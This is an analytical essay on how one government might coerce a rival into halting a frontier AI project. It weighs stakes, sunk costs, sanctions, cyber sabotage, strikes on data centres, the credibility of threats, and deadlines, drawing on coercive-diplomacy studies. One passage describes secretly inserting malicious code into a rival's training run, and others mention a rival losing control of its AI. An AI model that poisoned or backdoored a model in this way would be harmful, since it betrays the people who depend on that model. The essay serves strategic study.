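The more a rival fears falling behind, the harder it is to make it halt alone, and the easier it is to persuade it to halt if the demander halts too. So a government that demands a one-sided halt makes its demand harder to accept if it also tells the rival that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world.

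The last row describes a rival that fears losing control of its own AI. Suppose it thinks that finishing has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 200, for an average value of only 10. Evidence that the project endangers the rival itself could then do more to persuade it to stop than a large threat, if the rival believes it. The side demanding the halt has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, so the rival may discount anything that side says.

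### How big the stakes look to the rival

The values of V and A depend on what a government expects AI to do, and experts disagree widely about this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, takes an extreme view. It assumes that a leader who keeps control of AGI will dominate the other side in every domain, leaving the loser with almost nothing. It also assumes that both sides suffer the full catastrophe if the leader loses control.

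In the same model, a nuclear standoff works differently. If each side can strike back after an attack, a state that waits will survive, and the prize needed to justify striking first grows with the damage retaliation would do. In the model's AGI race, a state that waits has no such assurance of survival. A rival that accepted these assumptions would put A very high, and would also expect to suffer if it halted and the demander then lost control of its own AI. It would therefore have little reason to halt alone.

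Fearon is much less alarmed. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a state safely invade or disarm a nuclear power with well-organised forces. A nuclear state could answer threats over matters it considered vital by raising the risk of nuclear war, so AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over countries such as the United States or China. If he is right, both V and A are smaller than many people think. The rival would then lose less by halting, but the demander would also have less reason to insist on it.

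Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI's advantages will come gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Superintelligence would develop through many small steps, and new discoveries would still take years to test and turn into products. He adds that by most reports, Chinese experts don't see a decisive strategic defeat approaching, and they think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

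A government with that strategy would assign A a low value. It might lose fairly little by giving up a frontier project, provided it could keep using and adapting existing AI. It would lose more if it had to stop all AI development, because that would take away the part of the work it values most.

Each case depends on the rival's own estimate, which whoever makes the demand could easily misjudge. Slantchev warns that powerful states can fail to coerce a determined opponent if they underestimate how much it has at stake. They can also go to war because they overestimate the effort coercion would take.

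### What the model assumes

The model treats the rival as one decision-maker that cares only about average outcomes, but real governments may also care about risk. MIRI points out that cautious leaders might give up a project that was worth continuing on average because they feared losing a huge investment or starting a war. But leaders who already feel they are losing may take gambles that look bad on average, as prospect theory predicts. Uncertainty about AI could encourage either caution or worst-case thinking.

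In the model, failure is also complete and a halt is permanent. If sabotage would only delay the project, refusing is more attractive than it appears in the table. But if the rival can save its weights and resume work later, it also loses less by halting, since it keeps some chance of finishing. A temporary pause should therefore take less pressure to secure than a permanent end, although it also gives the demander less.

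The formula also assumes that the rival has only two options. In practice it might comply in part, move the work elsewhere, pretend to stop, or attack first. Slantchev describes a government that, when facing an ultimatum, prefers to wait if war seems avoidable but will strike first once it thinks an attack is more likely than not. In the formula, raising q, the chance that the demander will act, makes compliance more attractive. Beyond some point, raising q could instead persuade the rival that it has nothing to gain by waiting.

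Finally, the punishment counts only if halting would prevent it. If the rival expects the same sanctions or attacks whether or not it halts, qL appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A demander that is already imposing harsh sanctions for other reasons may have little left to threaten, though it could offer to lift some of them, which would count as part of R in the model.

### Money already spent

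The formula leaves out sunk cost, the money the rival has already spent, because that money is gone whether or not the rival halts. Past spending still affects the decision indirectly, since it bought chips, buildings and research that lower the remaining cost and raise the chance of finishing. A rival that has spent a great deal may therefore be right to resist a halt demand more strongly.

Many people also give weight to past spending for its own sake, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran the best-known experiments in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one, they asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that could build a plane invisible to radar, after a competitor had brought out a faster and cheaper one. Among participants told that the company had already completed 90% of its $10 million project, 41 of 48 chose to spend the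 last 10% on finishing it. Among those told that the company had not yet begun and could spend its last $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 chose to do so.

Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect with real money. They sold theatre season tickets to 60 people, randomly charging some the full price of $15 and giving the others an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who received a discount. The difference largely disappeared in the second half.

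In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a scenario from a later study with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined paying for it said they were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free. The gap was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but slightly larger than in the original study.

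The sunk cost effect is less consistent when people make repeated decisions or use a product at home. Daniel Friedman and colleagues, in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure and could pay to move to another island. If sunk costs mattered, players should have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but the effects were small and erratic. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold households a water disinfectant and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010) reports no consistent evidence that paying more made people use it more. Households that had agreed to a higher price used it more because they were keener on it to begin with.

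For an AI project, the most relevant question is whether people continue because of the money they have already spent or because they are nearly finished. The aircraft scenario cannot separate these, because the company that had spent $9 million had also completed 90% of the project. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two independently in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993) and found that people were much more willing to continue when a project was closer to completion, while the amount already spent made no clear difference. Some of what looks like a sunk-cost effect may therefore be a sensible response to a low remaining cost, or a desire to finish.

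Even a strong sunk-cost effect would matter less in the model than the change in p and C. The rival spends 35 between the early and late stages. If its leaders felt all of that as an extra loss from halting, the late project's requirement would rise from 100 to 135. The change in p and C raises the requirement by 80, more than twice as much.

Responsibility for the original decision may matter more than the money already spent. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic study of escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action. Staw asked 240 business students to allocate research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen, and then all of them allocated another $20 million. When the first investment had gone badly,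 students who had made it themselves gave the same division about $13 million of the new money, compared with about $9.4 million from students who had not.

Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek ran seven experimental comparisons, some about advertising and product design, and found little sign of escalation. Evidence from real organisations is more favourable to Staw. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), he, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers may have found it easier to admit mistakes that weren't theirs, but a bank's owners may also have hired them to deal with the bad loans.

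None of these studies is about governments facing foreign threats. Their participants were mostly deciding whether to continue something that was going badly, whereas a rival may be told to stop because its project is going well. Its leaders would then have no failure to justify, and their reluctance to give up a success would need no psychological explanation.

### The people who depend on the work

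A government also has to consider the companies, investors and officials that a halt would hurt. Their stake has grown quickly. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026: Amazon $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. The first four will spend nearly three times as much as they did two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

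China spends much less than the United States, but its investment is also growing fast. Rhodium Group's September 2026 study, *Examining China's AI Financing*, projects that Chinese AI investment will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. It estimates China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level.

These totals overstate what a demand to halt would put at risk. They cover data centres and equipment used for many purposes, including running existing models for customers, and most of that business would continue if one frontier project stopped. Fewer people have a reason to resist a narrower demand. A company could keep selling its existing models under a ban on larger training runs, but an order to shut down its data centres would cut off its income.

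*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent over $515 billion of the $720–740 billion they planned to invest in 2026. The money already spent was a sunk cost, and the remaining cost of the year's plan was at most about $225 billion.

Some of the spending still to come is also unavoidable. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending on leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. If a company must pay for a data centre whether or not it uses it, halting doesn't save that money, so C should exclude it. Long-term contracts can therefore make an early project harder to stop, like one nearer completion. If the early project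 in the model has already signed contracts for 30 of its remaining 40, only 10 is avoidable, and the requirement rises from 20 to 50.

Some investors, however, might welcome a halt as an excuse for the companies to spend less. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five American companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the fall partly to worries about how much the companies were spending, along with a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A sudden halt could still be very damaging, because technology companies make up so much of the stock market and increasingly borrow to pay for their investments.

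Chinese companies are under similar financial pressure. Revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending, according to Rhodium's figures in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flows. Rhodium's Logan Wright thinks a shortage of money will probably be a bigger obstacle in the long run than a shortage of chips. A halt would relieve that pressure, but a company that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), a Chinese business site's commentary on Alibaba and Tencent, argues that, for this reason, the race is unlikely to stop within a year. The two companies together made about 120 billion yuan of capital investments in a single quarter.

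This is harm A applied to companies. A government that halted its whole industry at once would spare each company the fear of losing to domestic competitors, though not to foreign ones.

Governments have their own stake in AI projects. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, raised its planned investment for 2026 by at least 25% and gave a larger share of the budget to domestic chips, partly in response to Beijing's wishes (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). China's chip industry, and the officials responsible for the country's self-sufficiency, therefore benefit from AI projects whether or not any of them produces AGI. A demand to halt that threatened those benefits would meet resistance from people with little interest in superintelligence.

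Private funding also changes who gains from stopping. In the model, the rival saves C by halting. But if investors are funding the project, most of that saving goes to them, while the government deciding whether to halt has to worry about falling behind. A government that ignored the saving altogether would need 60 instead of 20 to halt the early project. MIRI adds that a government may hesitate to interfere with private companies for fear of hurting its country's chance of winning. To such a government, letting the work continue feels like the cautious choice, and complying with anyone else's demand would first require ordering its own companies to stop.

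## Making the threat believable, and what follows a refusal

*Refining MAIM* separates capability (the technical means to carry out a threat) from will (the resolve to do so despite the harm to oneself). A state may have one without the other. The United States and China could each damage some of the other's data centres, but doing so might start a war, so each can believe the other is able to attack and still expect that it won't. Capability also affects will, because a government is less willing to run a large risk for an attack that will probably fail.

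### Sanctions and chip controls

Governments use economic pressure more readily than any other kind. Chip controls leave installed chips running, so they do the most harm to a project that still has to expand and the least to one whose final training run has begun. They also hurt the demander, because its chipmakers lose customers and the rival gains a reason to build up its own suppliers and may retaliate with trade restrictions. The demander can bear this harm, and the risk of war is small, so a threat of sanctions is easy to believe. The demander can also lift sanctions if the rival complies, whereas it can't restore a data centre it has bombed.

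MIRI wants states to draw their red lines at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, long before any project approaches intelligence recursion. Governments could then monitor and block the work in practice, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. But this advice may come too late for a state demanding a halt, since the rival may already have the chips it needs.

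### Cyber operations

Cyber operations can disrupt a project that already has its chips. They might spoil a training run, damage equipment or cut off a site's power, often without killing anyone. MIRI expects them only to slow the work, partly because developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. An attack on hardware would have to spread through different kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators might switch machines off before it got far. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

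More broadly, Sulmeyer (2026) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Past operations may therefore be an equally poor guide to what a demander with very capable AI could do and to the defences of a rival that has such AI too.

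Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), suggests that a state could, without destroying anything, insert malicious code into a rival's training run, or merely claim to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use its own model for military work, which would reduce the value of finishing the project even if the chance of finishing it stayed the same.

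Cyberattacks also raise the problem of attribution, or working out who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that advanced AI could make this much harder by imitating other countries' methods. A demander can avoid the problem for its own attacks by admitting to them. But if a third country sabotaged the project after the rival had complied, the rival might blame the demander and conclude that halting had gained it nothing.

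Attribution also mattered in an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times for RAND and describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played the American president's senior national security officials and had to recommend a response to a crisis called Robot Insurgency. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack.

### Could strikes stop a project?

Missile or air strikes could do damage that takes far longer to repair than a spoiled training run, but they also carry the greatest risk of war. Writers disagree about whether strikes could stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues see data centres as large, exposed and dependent on fragile supply chains. A reader replying to Wildeford and Delaney's article defends this view, calling states "fully militarily capable" of crippling rival projects that need vast concentrations of compute. Mazarr, however,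 thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The number of data centres an attacker must disable to stop an AI project depends on how much of the country's compute the project needs. Suppose a country has ten data centres of equal size. If its most advanced training run needs eight of them at once, an attacker can stop the run by disabling three. If the run needs only two, the attacker has to disable nine. Threats of strikes are therefore much more believable against a project that uses most of its country's compute than against one that could move to other data centres.

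Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild destroyed sites, relocate training runs and increasingly spread the work across several places, and might also put data centres underground. In his own article, Delaney reports the opposite argument, that compute is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. Even a successful defence would take so much time and money that the attacker might catch up. This supports using strikes to gain time, but not necessarily to make the rival give up.

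The tabletop exercises that MIRI describes also suggest that sabotage would delay AI projects rather than halt them. In *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI's author had never seen unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in such a game, but called this a limited sample. The rules or a referee usually decide how much damage an attack does, so these results are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

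Stronger defences could make a confrontation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage work only if each side can see and disrupt the other's project.

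Delaney concludes that governments that want such a system to last should not give their AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and disrupt them without resorting to missiles. But weaker security could also let a rival steal the model's weights, and a government would have to be very confident in the system to accept that risk.

### Would the demander go through with it?

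Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest weakness of threats to sabotage AI is that the rival can deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

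Nuclear deterrence has less of this weakness. According to Wildeford and Delaney, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear, and the victim can expect to have enough weapons left for a devastating reply. AI development may produce no comparable event to react to, and an attack on a project may fail. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction because it depends on someone being ready to strike first.

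The demander also has to trust its intelligence about the rival's progress, which Mazarr doubts would be reliable enough to justify a war. A demander that waits for better information may wait too long, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block the attack. MIRI adds that a demander using threats to obtain inspections might not be able to tell when to carry out the threat without those inspections.

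Norms might also hold a government back. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is currently a normal activity, while firing missiles at data centres is far outside accepted behaviour. Delaney adds that strategic thinking can change quickly, and gives the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

Data centres are already military targets in some conflicts. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals. But striking a site in a small Gulf state is much less dangerous than striking one in the United States or China. The Gulf attacks make it harder to regard data centres as off limits, but they are weak evidence of what a government would risk to stop a nuclear-armed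 rival's project.

Delaney has put rough odds on the whole sequence, with the United States leading in AI and China trying to stop it:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

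Multiplying these gives about 25%. The first two figures imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause a substantial delay, and the last implies that the United States would continue after 40% of them. These are one researcher's judgements, and a small change to each would noticeably change the result. But they quantify the difference between delaying a project by force and persuading a government to end it.

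### After a refusal

If the rival refuses, the demander can carry out its threat, start with a smaller action, or back down. If the rival can work out which of these the demander would prefer, it can largely judge whether to take the threat seriously.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt is worth 60 to the demander. An attack has a 50% chance of causing an equally valuable delay, so its average benefit is 30, but the expected harm from retaliation and the risk of war is 50. Attacking therefore leaves the demander 20 worse off than if it had never made a demand. Backing down leaves it 10 worse off in lost credibility if the demand was private and 25 worse off if it was public. In this example, the demander does better to attack after a refusal only if the demand was public, so a rival who knows this has little reason to believe a private threat.

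| Outcome for the demander | Private demand | Public demand |
|---|---|---|
| The rival halts | +60 | +60 |
| The rival refuses and the demander attacks | −20 | −20 |
| The rival refuses and the demander backs down | −10 | −25 |

After a private demand, the demander would rather back down than attack, so a rival that understands this can safely refuse. After a public demand, the demander would rather attack, so the threat is believable, but only because the demander has made backing down so damaging to itself that it would choose an attack it expects to regret. The public demand is worth making only if the rival has more than a 25% chance of complying. The rival can also commit itself in advance. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation against sabotage, which would make attacking worse for the demander and might stop even a public threat from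 being believable.

Carrying out the full threat at once leaves the demander with little to bargain with. If the attack destroys the project, it has succeeded by brute force. If the project survives, the rival has already suffered most of the harm that halting would have avoided, and may be angrier and better prepared. A demander that still hopes to change the rival's decision needs to hold back some of the threatened harm.

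Delaney expects a state to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time for negotiation. Showing seriousness could matter especially for China, which has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so the United States might mistake a genuine threat for a bluff. Beyond these first measures, Delaney lists assassinations of researchers, conventional strikes and nuclear use, each much less likely than the one before.

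Threats of small steps are easier to believe because the demander has less to lose by carrying them out, but such steps also hurt the rival less and give it time to disperse its equipment, strengthen its defences or hurry to finish. The rival can't undo past damage by complying, so its decision depends on what it expects next. Gradual escalation works best if the rival expects each further step to be considerably worse and has no quick way to finish the project.

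A demander that backs down risks more than embarrassment, because the rival and other states may discount its later warnings, including warnings about matters it would fight over. Its leaders must also consider domestic critics. Delaney notes that militarists could prevail even where negotiation was the rational choice, because giving way would look weak. He is referring to the government under attack, but a demander whose bluff had failed would be similarly tempted to prove its resolve.

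### When a preventive attack becomes likely

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a future shift in power. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of the political conditions that make such an attack more or less likely, and applies it to three AGI scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

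One reason for the second finding is that a state that is behind, though it has more to fear, would have to start a war over a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet, against an opponent that may be stronger. A state that already had AGI would know more about what it stood to lose and might have better weapons. It would also be the least willing to offer a mutual halt. Without that offer, its rival would have to choose between being attacked and lasting inferiority, and in the model of the rival's choice, that case requires the most pressure.

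The newsletter Import AI says the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma for anyone advising governments: explaining how much AI could change the world might make leaders more inclined to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. A government arguing for a halt has a similar problem, because evidence that a project is dangerous may also convince the rival that the project is worth fighting for.

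Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a strategy game in which teams represent governments and other leading actors in the AI race. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. This seems to conflict slightly with Burdette and Demelash's finding, but players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, and the game shows only that such attacks happen, not that they are more common than attacks by the leader.

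### What advisers recommended in a RAND exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise fairly close to the situation before a halt demand. In six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants advised the American president in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

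The participants had to judge whether either claim was technically plausible before they could decide what to do. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, and favoured a response so fast that it would bypass the government's normal procedures.

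Participants disagreed about the danger as well as the deadline. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many participants recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies, but these measures would not stop the Chinese programme.

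The exercise suggests that the American government might struggle to agree on an ultimatum. Officials could accept the same intelligence and still disagree about whether to threaten, negotiate or race. A rival that could see this disagreement would have some reason to doubt the threat. The exercise tested advice, not coercion, so it can't show how China would respond to an ultimatum.

### The argument over studying strikes

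CNAS started a public argument about attacks on data centres in 2026. At an online event, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at CNAS, called for preparations for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post story that the blogger ludditus quotes in *Quick Luddite Notes*. Stokes wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The executive summary of CNAS's August report, which proposes the scenario exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, does not mention strikes.

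Accounts of the report soon blurred the distinction between studying strikes and proposing them. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the report as suggesting strikes and says the idea was widely criticised as reckless. A headline on the Chinese site china.com, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), calls the idea reckless in the extreme. Hendrycks and colleagues have faced a similar objection and deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

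A government can reasonably study strikes in private. If it has thought through the consequences, it is less likely to improvise in a crisis, and it may discover that its plan wouldn't work. Public discussion is riskier, because the rival may take it as evidence of intent and start dispersing its projects. It also does little to make a future threat believable, since a think tank's proposal doesn't commit the government to anything.

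### The case for making no demand

Some analysts would rather prepare for a rival's success than threaten to prevent it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

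Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It combines a pledge not to attack the other side's AI with close monitoring of foreign progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large effort to make society harder to harm. That effort includes better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, disaster recovery and work on keeping AI under control. The United States would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to escape a response.

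These strategies reduce what a state loses by coming second, and so give it less reason to threaten anyone. They also avoid the problem of what to do after a refusal. But they may not help enough if one side gains a sudden, decisive lead. Mazarr thinks such a lead is unlikely but accepts that a single profound threshold could change the situation. A resilient society also wouldn't necessarily be safe if a rival lost control of a superintelligent system.

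If both countries hide and disperse their AI projects, each is safer from attack, but neither can threaten the other's work as effectively or easily check that it has stopped. This makes it hard for either government to keep the option of demanding a halt.

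## Setting a deadline

A compellent demand needs a deadline, because otherwise the rival can keep putting off compliance. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, like the minefield in Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, which lies unused if the enemy never crosses it. Choosing the deadline is difficult: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary."

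Stalling does the most damage when the project being stopped advances in the meantime. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, criticises Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban crisis, for telling the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. The Soviets needed to stall only until their missiles were operational. A rival with an AI project could likewise keep training while it agreed to talks and asked for clarifications.

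The opposite mistake is to schedule the punishment before compliance is due, as in Schelling's example of a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. If compliance takes longer than the pressure can last, the demander can take a pledge or a hostage at the outset and use it to enforce the rest of the demand. When the British bombed the villages of raiding Arab tribes, they demanded a fine and hostages as well as an end to the raids. An AI developer could end a training run almost at once, but a promise not to resume it has no finishing date, so a deadline can cover only the halt.

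### George's four forms

The American political scientist Alexander George preferred the term "coercive diplomacy", which he reserved for threats meant to stop or undo something an adversary had already begun. A halt demand fits that definition. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, distinguish four forms, which differ mainly in how they use time:

- An *ultimatum* combines a demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment for refusing.
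- A *tacit ultimatum* has no stated time limit, but the demander conveys urgency in other ways, such as by moving troops.
- With *try-and-see*, the demander makes one threat or takes one action, then waits to see whether it works before trying another.
- With a *gradual turning of the screw*, the demander warns at the outset that pressure will rise step by step, but sets no date.

George and Simons compare seven American attempts at coercion between 1941 and 1991. Four used an open or tacit ultimatum, of which two clearly succeeded (Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962) and two clearly failed (Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990–91). The other three used milder forms of pressure, which failed against North Vietnam and had ambiguous results against Libya and Nicaragua. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but concede that their cases can't settle the question. In both successes,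 Kennedy also had limited aims, offered concessions as well as threats, and deliberately slowed events, particularly over Cuba, to give diplomacy time.

A rival may dismiss an ultimatum as a bluff, find giving in too humiliating, or comply just enough to reduce the pressure. It may also believe the threat and attack first, as Japan did after the United States cut off its oil in July 1941. Washington announced no deadline, but Japan's need for oil created one, and its leaders decided to go to war by early December unless the Americans softened their demand that Japan leave China. Chip controls create similar but weaker pressure, because chips, unlike oil, aren't used up.

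### Jakobsen's conditions

The Danish political scientist Peter Viggo Jakobsen makes a stronger claim for deadlines. Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, argues that coercion is bound to fail against a highly committed opponent unless it includes all of the following:

1. A credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost.
2. A deadline for compliance.
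3. Credible assurances against further demands.
4. An inducement to comply.

The deadline is meant to show resolve and limit delaying tactics. Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee success, because the opponent may miscalculate or prefer defeat to giving in.

Jakobsen counts 37 Western attempts at coercive diplomacy between 1990 and 2005, only five of which brought lasting success. Of the 21 attempts to stop military aggression, six met all four conditions, and all six brought at least temporary compliance. That record is impressive, but it is easier to judge a threat credible after it has worked.

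Jakobsen's tables also allow a comparison based on deadlines alone. Eight of the 16 attempts to stop aggression that included a deadline brought at least temporary compliance, compared with one of the five that did not. The pattern is reversed for programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, which are more like an AI project. One of two completed attempts with a deadline brought at least temporary compliance, compared with four of five without one. These numbers are far too small to show that deadlines do harm. But two of the five lasting successes, against Iraq in 1996 and Libya in 2003, had no deadline in his tables, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a deadline is indispensable.

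None of the attempts against weapons programmes met all four conditions, because Western states could not use force to deny the opponent its objectives quickly and with few losses. That condition would probably be even harder to meet against a nuclear-armed rival with many data centres.

### The January 1991 deadline

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After months of tightening sanctions, the UN Security Council (1990) gave it nearly seven weeks, until 15 January 1991, to leave. The Council called this interval a "pause of goodwill" and authorised Kuwait's allies to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by then. In George's terms, the coalition had moved from a gradual turning of the screw to an ultimatum.

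American officials first worried that Saddam Hussein would think they were bluffing. The date initially marked the earliest that war could begin. According to George and Simons, it later became more like a true deadline, partly because officials feared that Saddam would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal to weaken the pressure. Journalists called such a withdrawal the administration's "nightmare scenario".

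On 12 January, three days before the deadline, President Bush acknowledged that it was now "almost impossible" for Iraq to withdraw in time. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout* reported an estimated 250,000 Iraqi troops in Kuwait. Bush said that Saddam could still avert war by immediately starting a large-scale, unconditional withdrawal, in effect requiring Iraq to start withdrawing by the deadline rather than finish.

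It is unclear how long a withdrawal would have taken. According to *My Final Visit with Saddam Hussein*, a Soviet negotiator's account in Time of talks held during the war, Iraq insisted on six weeks for technical reasons, then settled for three. If six weeks had been necessary, the January deadline would have left Saddam only a few days to decide, but Iraq had an obvious motive to exaggerate. In February, Bush set separate deadlines for starting and finishing the withdrawal. Iraq had until noon the next day to start and seven days to finish, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Iraq did not comply, and the ground war began.

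Iraq made no serious start on withdrawing, so lack of time doesn't explain the failure in January. George and Simons think Saddam probably rejected the ultimatum at least partly because accepting it would have been humiliating and politically damaging. A deadline also does little to frighten a leader who thinks he can survive what follows it, and Saddam seems to have expected the coalition to break up. The historian Amatzia Baram, in a Washington Institute discussion of captured Iraqi records, adds that Saddam was confident his forces could fight the Americans to a standstill, and that his advisers avoided giving him bad news.

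The coalition also offered little in return for compliance. Jakobsen lists sanctions, threats of force and a deadline for this stage of the crisis, but no inducements or assurances. When a reporter asked on 12 January whether it was time to give Saddam a way out, Bush answered "absolutely not". Nobody can say whether a better offer would have worked.

### A time budget

A demander has to set a deadline that leaves it time to act while its threat could still stop the AI project. The threat might stop working when the rival finishes the model, or earlier, if the rival has spread the work too widely to attack. Before making the demand, the demander needs time to detect the danger and deliberate. After the deadline, it needs time to verify whether the rival has stopped and, if not, to carry out the threat. The rival's time to comply is limited to what remains between these two periods.

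Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is 16 weeks from completion. Detection takes four weeks, deliberation three, verification two and execution one, which leaves the rival six weeks. If its government needs two weeks to decide and one to shut the work down, it can meet the deadline with three weeks to spare.

| Situation | Weeks to completion | Weeks the demander needs | Weeks left for the rival |
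|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Detection takes 8 weeks | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Detection takes 10 weeks | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Work goes 25% faster | 12.8 | 10 | 2.8 |
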